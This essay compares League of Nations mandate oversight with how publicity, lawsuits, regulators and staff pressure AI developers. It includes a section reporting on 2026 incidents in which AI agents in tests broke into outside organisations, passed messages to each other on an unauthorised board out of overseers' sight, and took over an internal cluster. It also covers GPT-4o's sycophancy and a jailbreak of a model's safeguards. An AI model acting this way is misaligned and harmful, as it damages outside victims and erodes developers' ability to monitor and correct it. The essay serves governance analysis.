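On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and could feed their anger or encourage impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users, AI experts and former technology executives had complained that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions.

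No regulator or court could have acted in three days, so users' public complaints are the best explanation for the withdrawal. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their doubts did not stop the release, because people in the company's trials seemed to like the model.

Reporters probably influenced OpenAI's explanation more than its withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. OpenAI published a much fuller account on 2 May.

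Users do not always press for safety, however. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many people missed the older model's warmth and demanded it back, though critics still considered it too agreeable. OpenAI again responded quickly, restoring it for paying subscribers within days.

### Lawsuits over young users

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it would soon offer parental controls. It introduced them on 29 September.

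No judge had ruled on the case by then, so the lawsuit had worked mainly as publicity. OpenAI may already have been preparing the controls, since it could hardly have planned them in a day. But the pressure grew over the next few weeks. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, wrote to the company about young users' safety. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about chatbots and children. On 16 September, hours before Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee, OpenAI announced that it would try to estimate users' ages.

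Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, gave up more when it said in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which were its main product. A Florida mother had sued it a year earlier over the death of her 14-year-old son, and it had since added milder protections. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The day before, two senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The company had almost certainly made its decision before then, but it probably knew that legislators were considering a ban.

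### Grok and the threat of fines

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Researchers had found it producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. On 9 January, xAI limited the image tools on the social network X to paying subscribers. British ministers had already warned that X could face heavy fines or a block, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* (2026).

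Lawmakers and victims called the change insulting and ineffective. It also did not cover the separate Grok app, which still made images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

X went further on 14 January, when it announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in images. California's attorney general had just opened an investigation and several countries had taken action, according to AFP's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, was also investigating. It could fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global revenue, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

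SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported that at least part of the new restriction applied only where such images were illegal. This suggests that X was thinking about penalties, since a company that mainly feared losing disgusted users would have had reason to stop the images everywhere. The public outcry still mattered, because it brought in the regulators. Two days after the SiliconANGLE article, *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026) relayed reports that the feature was still available in other applications.

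### The break-ins of 2026

Anyone could see what Grok was producing, but outsiders had a much harder time noticing when AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during training or testing. Some of the affected organisations did not notice either. Four developers had such cases in 2026, and the table shows what happened just before each developer spoke publicly.

| Developer | When the break-ins happened | What came just before | What the developer disclosed |
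|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face reported an attack by an unidentified AI agent | Its models' responsibility, on 21 July |
| Anthropic | January to mid-2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | Three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September |
| Meta | Before August | A report by The Information | One incident, on 5 August |
| OpenAI | Various | Outside researchers linked its agents to a May attack on RubyGems | Six more incidents, on 16 September |
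| Google | May | Questions from the Wall Street Journal | Three incidents, on 18 September |

Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its own models to the attack the next day. Hugging Face was already investigating by then, so OpenAI could not have expected to keep its part secret for long. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that security researchers and executives were nonetheless pressing OpenAI to publish more.

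The fuller account included facts that made OpenAI look worse. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant this was. They had the affected software repaired, and the tests resumed.

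OpenAI also allowed an investigation by outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had at first said the models were trying to get the solutions to a test, but the researchers thought they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored.

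The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete. But it could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. The public therefore had independent evidence of what the agents had done, but had to rely on OpenAI's own account of most of what it had changed.

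Those changes were expensive, by OpenAI's account. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they can use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

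Public embarrassment is only one possible reason for this. The agents had also taken over a research cluster inside OpenAI, and any company would want to prevent a repeat of that. OpenAI said it was also responding to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. Publicity better explains the detailed report and the invitation to outsiders, because OpenAI needed neither to secure its computers.

Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing its own tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all cyber tests that day. Its models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them before it published, and neither had noticed. This is the clearest case of one company's public trouble causing another to look for problems. Publishing did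 not require much courage, though, because Irregular, the security firm that had built the tests, also knew about the incidents, and Anthropic could say that they seemed less serious than OpenAI's.

Anthropic later withdrew part of that defence. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

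Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the ones involved. The UN's records of visiting missions contain no equally direct example of preparation for outside scrutiny uncovering a problem. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Its agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

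The company also changed how it runs tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a monitor that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, and new rules for outside testers who use models without the usual cyber safeguards. By default, these testers must now keep cyber tests off the internet. Anthropic had stopped its tests a week before the public knew about the incidents, so public anger cannot explain that decision, though fear of it might.

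Meta confirmed its incident when The Information was reporting it and promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). Google stayed silent for longer. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, but Google did not think its three incidents needed public disclosure. Google's reasons were that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

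Publicity seems not to have changed Google's conduct in this case. Google stayed silent through two months of headlines about its rivals. When it did speak, it said it had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing. But Irregular said it had resolved the known problems weeks earlier, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. The newspaper's questions made public information that Google had withheld, but apparently did not make Google's tests safer.

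The victim of an attack by AI agents can go months without knowing whom to blame. RubyGems, which distributes software packages, suspended new registrations on 12 May because of a large attack. Four months later, three outside researchers traced it to agents that were probably OpenAI's. Willison (2026) explained in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that many of the packages had "oai" in their names or authors' details, and that the agents used tricks similar to those of other agents OpenAI had already acknowledged. The researchers said OpenAI had not told RubyGems. Willison thought OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own records or decided not to report it, and that both were bad.

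OpenAI was investigating the researchers' report by 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The next day it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It must have been working on at least some of this before the RubyGems story appeared, but the story may have affected when OpenAI announced it.

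### Staff who speak out

An employee might have told RubyGems or a regulator about such an attack much earlier. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had left without signing.

Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI therefore gave up little by making the change, and it needed to keep the trust of people it wanted to hire. Still, this was one of the quickest responses to publicity about an AI company, and probably the clearest case in which staff were the audience that mattered.

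In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has provided part of what the letter requested. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

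These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Someone who saw agents exchanging messages at OpenAI in May 2026 might not have qualified for protection, since California later said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold. California's general employment law would still protect an employee who reported a suspected crime to the authorities.

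The European Union's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employee who uses one of these routes is more likely to stay anonymous than one who talks to a reporter, but the public may never learn what the employee reported.

### Where the public can complain

Neither the British nor the American AI safety institute appears to have a duty to receive or answer complaints from the public. The published duties of the American centre, CAISI, do not include one, and the British institute has no statute of its own that could create one. Someone in Britain can ask an MP to question a minister, as happened over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the League, by contrast, a petition that met the rules at least reached the Mandates Commission, along with a reply from the government that ran the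 territory.

Regulators offer a little more opportunity to complain. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, and lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. A complainant still has to know that something has happened and who was responsible, and RubyGems lacked that knowledge in May.

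Public incident databases help keep cases from being forgotten. A nonprofit has run the AI Incident Database since 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors check submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that collects cases from news reports. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) appeared there the day after Meta confirmed the incident. The entry had an AI-generated summary and a notice that the information did not represent the organisation's official views. It described "an attempted cyberattack", although Meta had said its model "exploited a security vulnerability" in another company.

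A database that relies on the news cannot reveal much that reporters have missed, and neither database can make a company reply. Individuals sometimes keep more useful records. By October 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) contained quotations, links and dates for most of that year's known break-ins. It also included the Wikimedia Foundation's search for OpenAI's agents, which followed researchers' discovery of them on other wikis. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that the agents had edited its pages and tried to exploit one of its tools.

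A lawsuit is the only way a complainant can force a company to respond. A family that sues can demand internal documents if the case goes far enough, and a company that ignores the claim may lose by default. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the person suing normally has to show a particular injury. Companies can also settle, which may compensate a family while keeping the evidence private.

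States can sue over wider harms. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI had announced its main changes almost three months earlier, so the suit cannot have caused them, although the company may have expected to be sued. Legislators can also question executives in person. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australian parliamentarians that staff could now intervene immediately if a model in training used the internet improperly. OpenAI had added that monitoring after a breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

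### Reputation when customers cannot judge safety

Users could recognise GPT-4o's flattery after a few conversations, but they can't tell whether a company isolates its test computers properly or reads its agents' messages. Even a business customer with a security team would normally have to trust the developer's account. The public therefore depended on victims with good monitoring, persistent outsiders or a journalist with a source to learn about most of these break-ins.

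A damaged reputation also hurts a company less if its rivals have had the same problem. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real systems during tests run by Irregular. A customer who left one of these companies over this would have found few other leading developers without a similar record. Rival companies may hesitate to criticise each other for the same reason that colonial powers did. When Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, it commended OpenAI for publishing.

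A break-in can advertise a model's abilities. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and one of its analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of having three victims. The joke is unfair, because Anthropic had to tell the victims anyway. But businesses that want a capable security tool might still see the news as evidence of the model's abilities, and they would not necessarily buy less.

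In these cases, none of the companies cited pressure from investors or business customers when explaining what they did. Investors and customers may have applied pressure privately, but the public evidence suggests that companies responded to users when the fault was visible, and to legal risk when the change was likely to cost more. Staff had the most influence over how OpenAI treated its employees.

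Competition makes expensive precautions harder to sustain. OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they could slow down when both paused some training in the summer of 2026. But they paused within weeks of each other, so each had less reason to fear that the other would move ahead. Anthropic's post in August said that many of its employees and some senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. The company wanted a lawful way for developers to verify one another's restraint. Such verification would matter less if customers reliably rewarded the first company to slow down.

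## When powers refused, withdrew or tried to annex

Publicity and complaints work best on governments and companies that want to stay on good terms with their critics. Some mandatory powers tried to escape supervision. South Africa claimed sovereignty over its mandate, and Japan left the League but kept its islands. Britain hoped to merge one territory with its colonies and gave up another on terms favourable to Britain. The League, and later the UN, could respond only with resolutions and legal opinions.

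### South Africa's claim to sovereignty

The Covenant did not say who owned a mandated territory. Lawyers disagreed about whether sovereignty belonged to the League, the inhabitants or the mandatory powers, according to a chapter by Mamadou Hébié and Paula Baldini Miranda da Cruz in *Peace Through Law* (Erpelding, Hess and Ruiz Fabri, 2019). This mattered because an owner could keep a territory for good or annex it, whatever the Mandates Commission advised.

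Smuts told the League in 1922 that class C mandates were "in effect not far removed from annexation". In June 1926 South Africa signed a treaty with Portugal on the border between South West Africa and Angola. Its preamble stated that South Africa "possesses sovereignty" over South West Africa. The Commission doubted that this correctly described a mandatory power's position. In March 1927 the Council noted the Commission's comment but declined to say where sovereignty lay, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

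The Commission repeatedly raised the question of sovereignty. Later in 1927 it asked New Zealand to explain a speech in which one of the country's representatives had called Western Samoa "part of the British Empire" and Samoans "British subjects". The Commission then made clear that New Zealand was not sovereign over Western Samoa.

In April 1930 Arthur Henderson, the British Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that the Council had unanimously agreed that sovereignty "in the traditional sense" did not belong to the mandatory power (Hansard 1930). Britain and France sat on the Council, so they had accepted a limit on their own rights in Tanganyika, Syria and elsewhere. German pressure probably helped, since Germany stood to gain if no other power could own its former colonies.

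The decision brought South Africa no penalty at the time, and the country went on governing the territory as before. Greenberg finds it hard not to cringe at the efforts of Daniel van Rees, the Dutch member, who spent months establishing the Commission's legal authority while colonial officers ignored him. But the main colonial powers had now agreed on the record that a mandate was not a possession.

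### Tanganyika, Kenya and Uganda

Britain's plan for a union in East Africa tested the same principle. In 1926 Leo Amery, the Colonial Secretary, said that Britain's mandate in Tanganyika was "by no means temporary tenure or lease from the League". He said Britain had obligations to the League but held the territory in its own right under the Treaty of Versailles, which was what white settlers deciding whether to invest there wanted to hear.

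The mandate allowed Britain to join Tanganyika to neighbouring territories in a customs, fiscal and administrative union or federation, provided that this did not breach the mandate's other terms. Britain could therefore argue that its plan was legal, but the Commission could respond that a federation dominated by Kenya's settlers would in practice end Tanganyika's separate status. Germany's threat to take Britain to the Permanent Court gave the Commission's argument more force.

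The plan also had opponents who cared little about the League. Africans in all three territories and Indians in East Africa objected to it. The Depression also made a new layer of government look expensive. In 1931 a joint committee of Parliament heard African witnesses and advised against a formal union.

Neither Kenya nor Uganda was a mandate, so if the League had been the main obstacle, Britain could have united those two and left Tanganyika out. It did not, which suggests that local opposition and cost would probably have defeated the plan anyway. The mandate may have mattered more by giving opponents inside the British government a respectable argument. One of them, Amery's deputy Ormsby-Gore, saw no reason why Tanganyika could not become an independent African state, as Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation.

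The mandate still left room for closer practical ties. In 1948, after Tanganyika had become a trust territory, Britain set up an East Africa High Commission to run services such as railways and posts for Tanganyika, Kenya and Uganda. But Tanganyika kept its own government and became independent separately in 1961.

### Britain's exit from Iraq

In November 1929 Britain announced that it would recommend Iraq for membership of the League in 1932, which would end the mandate. Greenberg writes that British policymakers had grown impatient with the Commission's oversight and the cost of the occupation. Hébié and Baldini Miranda da Cruz put more weight on the cost and on Iraqi resistance to British rule. Iraqis had rebelled in 1920, before the Commission first met, so supervision can explain only part of Britain's wish to leave.

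Britain planned to keep what it valued most in Iraq, military access and oil. A treaty of June 1930 gave it air bases and the right to move troops through the country for 25 years, and a company with a large British share continued to control most of the oil. Iraq's ministers would take over governing, and Britain would no longer have to answer to the League for them.

The Mandates Commission was sceptical of independence for Iraq, which it had never expected to consider so soon, and many of its members thought Arabs unfit to govern themselves. Members also worried, with better reason, that Iraq's Assyrians, Kurds and other minorities would lose their only route to the League. Francis Humphrys, the British High Commissioner, assured the Commission in 1931 that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of its confidence.

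In return for its consent, the League obtained the share in Iraq's oil for German and Italian interests, and a declaration from Iraq in May 1932. In the declaration, Iraq promised equality before the law, religious freedom, schooling in minority languages and, for ten years, equal trading terms for League members. It accepted that its promises on minorities were matters of international concern, which any member of the Council could raise. Iraq joined the League that October.

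The guarantees to minorities failed within a year. In August 1933 Iraqi soldiers and tribesmen killed hundreds of Assyrians, and possibly several thousand, around the northern village of Simele. Britain still had forces in the country but did not stop the killing. In response, the Council set up a committee to find the Assyrians a home elsewhere. The committee considered Brazil and British Guiana, but neither scheme succeeded, and several thousand Assyrians eventually settled in French-run Syria.

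Continued British rule might not have prevented every such attack. But under the mandate, the Commission could at least have questioned a British official about Simele and asked again the next year, as it had over the Bahais. After 1932 it had nobody to question, because the League had given up its yearly examination in exchange for written promises.

Greenberg takes Pedersen's account to show that the Commission, by insisting that no power was sovereign over a mandate, encouraged governments to seek control through companies, bases and treaties instead. Such control could survive independence, as when Britain invaded independent Iraq in 1941 and removed a government it considered hostile.

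### Japan's islands

Japan announced in March 1933 that it was leaving the League, after the Assembly condemned its occupation of Manchuria. Its departure took effect two years later. Japan did not offer to give up its Pacific mandate, and the League did not demand that it do so.

Japan had a plausible legal case for keeping the islands after it left the League, because the Allies, not the League, had given them to Japan. Members of the Commission had acknowledged at their first session in 1921 that the Allied powers were in control and that the League had only a right of oversight. The opposing argument was that Article 22 required a mandatory power to govern "on behalf of the League", which a non-member could hardly claim to do. The Council never settled the matter, and no member wanted to fight Japan over it.

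Japan nevertheless continued to send annual reports until 1938, although the League could do nothing to a former member that stopped reporting. The reports are weaker evidence of successful supervision than they appear, because they were little burden to Japan and supported its claim that it still held the islands lawfully. Japan ended its remaining co-operation with League bodies in late 1938, when it was at war with China and cared less about its standing with the League.

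Japan's Pacific islands remained a mandate after Japan left the League of Nations, but the United States took control of them through war. American forces captured several of the most important islands in 1944, and in 1947 the whole group became a trust territory, where the United States tested nuclear weapons.

### South Africa refuses trusteeship

After the Second World War, South Africa wanted to annex South West Africa, while the other mandatory powers either placed their remaining mandates under UN trusteeship or gave them up. In 1946 South Africa told the General Assembly that it had consulted both the European and the African inhabitants, and asked the Assembly to approve the territory's incorporation. The Assembly refused on 14 December.

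South Africa then decided not to proceed with annexation, according to the International Court of Justice's *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950). This is one of the clearest cases of words alone stopping a government from doing something important. South Africa had troops and officials in the territory, and no other state was threatening to intervene. But Smuts, who was still prime minister, had helped write the preamble to the UN Charter and probably did not want to defy the new organisation in its first year.

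South Africa did not declare South West Africa annexed, but it obtained much of the practical benefit of annexation. It sent the UN a report on the territory in 1947. The National Party, which introduced apartheid, won power the next year and stopped the reports in 1949. The new government also gave the territory's white voters seats in the South African parliament.

South Africa argued that the mandate had ended with the League. Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023) dates this argument to 1946, but official statements from that time suggest otherwise. In April 1946 South Africa's representative told the League's last Assembly that the League's dissolution would "in no way" diminish his government's obligations. In July 1947 South Africa was still promising to govern "in the spirit of the existing Mandate".

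The UN asked the International Court of Justice for advice, and in July 1950 the Court held that the mandate was still in force. Its argument had three main steps:

- The mandate had never transferred the territory to South Africa. It had created an international status for the benefit of the inhabitants, and their rights did not depend on the League's survival.
- South Africa's only authority to govern came from the mandate. If the mandate had lapsed, so had that authority, and South Africa could not keep its rights while denying its duties.
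- The inhabitants' rights needed supervision to be effective. The UN had a body that could provide it, so South Africa had to send its reports and petitions to the General Assembly.

The Court also used South Africa's declarations of 1946 and 1947 as evidence that the country had recognised that its obligations continued. Diplomats had probably made these statements to reassure the League and win support for annexation, but their government could not easily withdraw them. The second step has no close equivalent for an AI developer that refuses testing, because its right to release a model does not come from an agreement with a safety institute.

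The Court also held, by eight votes to six, that the Charter did not oblige South Africa to accept a trusteeship agreement, which was an important victory for the country. It added that the UN's supervision should not exceed the League's. Because the League had no right to send visiting missions to South West Africa, the UN had none either.

### Five more rulings

South Africa rejected the opinion, which was not binding. In 1953 the General Assembly set up its own committee on South West Africa and told it to follow the old Mandates Commission's procedure for petitions as far as possible. The committee soon had to ask whether it could hear petitioners in person, because the League never had. UN staff compiled a dossier for the Court that included the Commission's debates and the mandatory powers' objections from 1926, according to the International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings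 of Petitioners by the Committee on South West Africa*. Those objections had prevented hearings under the League and nearly did so again thirty years later.

The table lists the Court's main rulings after 1950. Only the judgments could bind South Africa.

| Year | Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Opinion | Could the Assembly decide on reports and petitions by a two-thirds vote, although the League Council had needed unanimity? | Yes |
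| 1956 | Opinion | Could the UN committee hear petitioners in person? | Yes, if the Assembly authorised it |
| 1962 | Judgment | Could the Court hear a case brought by Ethiopia and Liberia? | Yes, by eight votes to seven |
| 1966 | Judgment | Did Ethiopia and Liberia have a legal right or interest in their claims? | No, by the president's casting vote |
| 1971 | Opinion | What followed legally from South Africa's continued presence? | The presence was illegal and had to end |

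None of this made South Africa co-operate. At a single meeting in December 1955, the General Assembly passed ten resolutions on the territory, including another request for reports and another recommendation of trusteeship.

In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa for a binding order. They relied on the clause in the mandate that let any League member take a dispute to the Permanent Court, and argued that apartheid in South West Africa violated the duty to promote the inhabitants' well-being. South African History Online links the growing hostility to South Africa to the Sharpeville massacre that March, when police killed 69 people at a protest.

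The Court accepted jurisdiction in 1962 and held hearings from March to November 1965, according to the International Court of Justice's *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)*. In July 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote. The Court rejected the claims because it found that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the matter (International Court of Justice, 1966). It did not decide whether apartheid was compatible with the mandate. The American judge Philip Jessup argued in his dissent that the Court was not justified in stopping "at the threshold" of a case that had been before it for six years (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Jessup*).

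The majority reasoned mainly that a mandatory power answered to the League as a body, not to individual members, for its duties towards the inhabitants. If that was right, Germany might have had no standing to enforce those duties in Tanganyika either. Germany's threat in the late 1920s may have been useful partly because no court had yet examined its legal basis.

The defeat led UN members to act more boldly. Pakistan's delegate told a meeting of Asian and African lawyers that his country was "thoroughly disappointed" in the Court, according to a record published by AALCO, which held the meeting. That October, the General Assembly declared that South Africa had forfeited the mandate and that the UN was now responsible for the territory. Quimbee's *Advisory Opinion on Namibia* notes that South Africa ignored the declaration.

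The Security Council then asked the Court about the legal consequences. The Court's 1971 opinion also obliged other states not to recognise South Africa's rule or help maintain it, although they could accept acts that protected the inhabitants' private rights and civil status, according to Past Paper Hero's *Advisory Opinion on Namibia, 1971 I.C.J. 16 (1971)*, a summary for law students.

### What brought independence

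South Africa agreed in December 1988 to leave Namibia, as the UN had renamed the territory, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990. The law had changed little since 1971, and the Security Council had approved a plan for UN-supervised elections in 1978, so neither can explain why South Africa agreed when it did.

The war better explains the timing of South Africa's withdrawal. The South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO) had been fighting South African rule since August 1966, a month after the court case failed. SWAPO cited the judgment as proof that it had to take up arms, but it had already been training fighters for several years, so the Court's decision did not cause the war. After Angola became independent in 1975, the fighting drew in South African and Cuban troops there. By 1988 the war was expensive for South Africa and the risk of heavy casualties was growing. American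 mediators arranged a settlement under which South Africa would leave Namibia and Cuba would withdraw about 50,000 troops from Angola.

Sanctions added to South Africa's costs. The UN imposed an arms embargo in 1977, which made it harder to replace aircraft lost in Angola. Foreign banks began calling in loans in 1985, and the United States and European governments restricted trade the next year. These measures were mainly a response to apartheid inside South Africa, not to its conduct in Namibia. The end of the Cold War also made it easier for the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba to agree.

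The legal record had more influence on the terms South Africa accepted. Namibia became independent as a single country after a UN-supervised election, and other governments had refused to recognise the separate ethnic homelands that South Africa had begun creating there. If the Assembly had approved annexation in 1946, SWAPO would have been asking the world to break up a member state, a precedent few governments in Africa or elsewhere would have wanted to set.

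Walvis Bay, the best harbour on Namibia's coast, shows what could happen without such a record. Britain had annexed it in 1878, before Germany colonised the surrounding land, so it was never formally part of the mandate. Although South Africa had governed it together with South West Africa for more than fifty years, it kept the port when Namibia became independent, on the ground that it was South African territory. It handed Walvis Bay over only in 1994, as apartheid was ending. South Africa also had military and commercial reasons to keep the harbour, but the port's different legal history gave it an argument it no longer had for the rest of the country.

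The status the Council affirmed in 1930 therefore helped keep Namibia's claim to independence alive for sixty years, but it did very little for the people who lived there in the meantime. In 1967, a year after the UN declared the mandate over, South Africa put 37 South West Africans on trial in Pretoria under a new terrorism law. The Security Council protested, but the trial went ahead. Andimba Toivo ya Toivo, a founder of SWAPO, received a 20-year sentence and was not released until 1984.

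## The threat of compulsion behind voluntary AI oversight

The League of Nations had no higher authority to call on when a power such as South Africa ignored it, but an AI safety institute belongs to a government that can legislate, sue or restrict exports. A developer that refuses to work with the institute has to consider what that government might do next. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models three days after their release.

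### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call this kind of background threat the "shadow of hierarchy". Fritz Scharpf used the phrase in the 1990s for negotiations in which the state could impose its own solution. In 2008 Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl applied it to industries that regulate themselves. In their account, legislators threaten to pass a law that firms would dislike, and the firms change their behaviour to avoid it. The government avoids the work of enforcing a law, and the firms keep some control over the details.

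A firm gains by cooperating when cooperation costs less than the cost of compulsion multiplied by the amount that refusing would raise the chance of compulsion. Suppose that giving testers an extra month would cost a developer $100 million and a strict law would cost it $1 billion. The developer should agree if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of the law by more than ten percentage points. But a law would affect every developer, while a developer that gives testers the extra month bears the whole cost of the delay. Each company therefore has a reason to let its rivals cooperate instead. An order aimed at a single company avoids this problem.

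Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse pointed out in 2010 that a government strong enough to make a credible threat has less need of voluntary cooperation, while a weak government that needs cooperation cannot make the threat. AI may be a partial exception, because even a powerful government depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

### The dispute over compliance

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s, most fully in their book *The New Sovereignty*, that states usually keep their treaty promises without much fear of punishment. When states fail to keep them, it is usually because of unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. Sanctions are expensive to impose, so governments use them rarely and inconsistently. The Chayeses preferred reporting, questioning and technical help, because a state that needs other states'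 cooperation does not want to keep explaining why it has broken its word. Members of the Mandates Commission, who saw themselves as helpers, might have agreed with much of this.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may show only that a treaty asked for little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger punishment for violations. Governments know this and tend to sign agreements they can keep without the threat of punishment. Counting kept promises therefore overstates how well treaties work without enforcement, because governments had little wish to break most of those promises.

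The fixes that developers made after government testing in 2025 fit both theories. Engineers and testers talked constantly, as the Chayeses would recommend, but the testers asked only for repairs that the companies wanted anyway. Only a request for something expensive, such as holding back a finished model, can distinguish the theories. The US government asked two companies to do that in June 2026.

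### From a voluntary framework to an export ban

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help the government choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The Commerce Department, which houses the American testing centre, only had to be consulted. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing.

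On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee, could access either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

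The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger, and said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. This account comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, but outsiders had little to check it against because the government had not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted.

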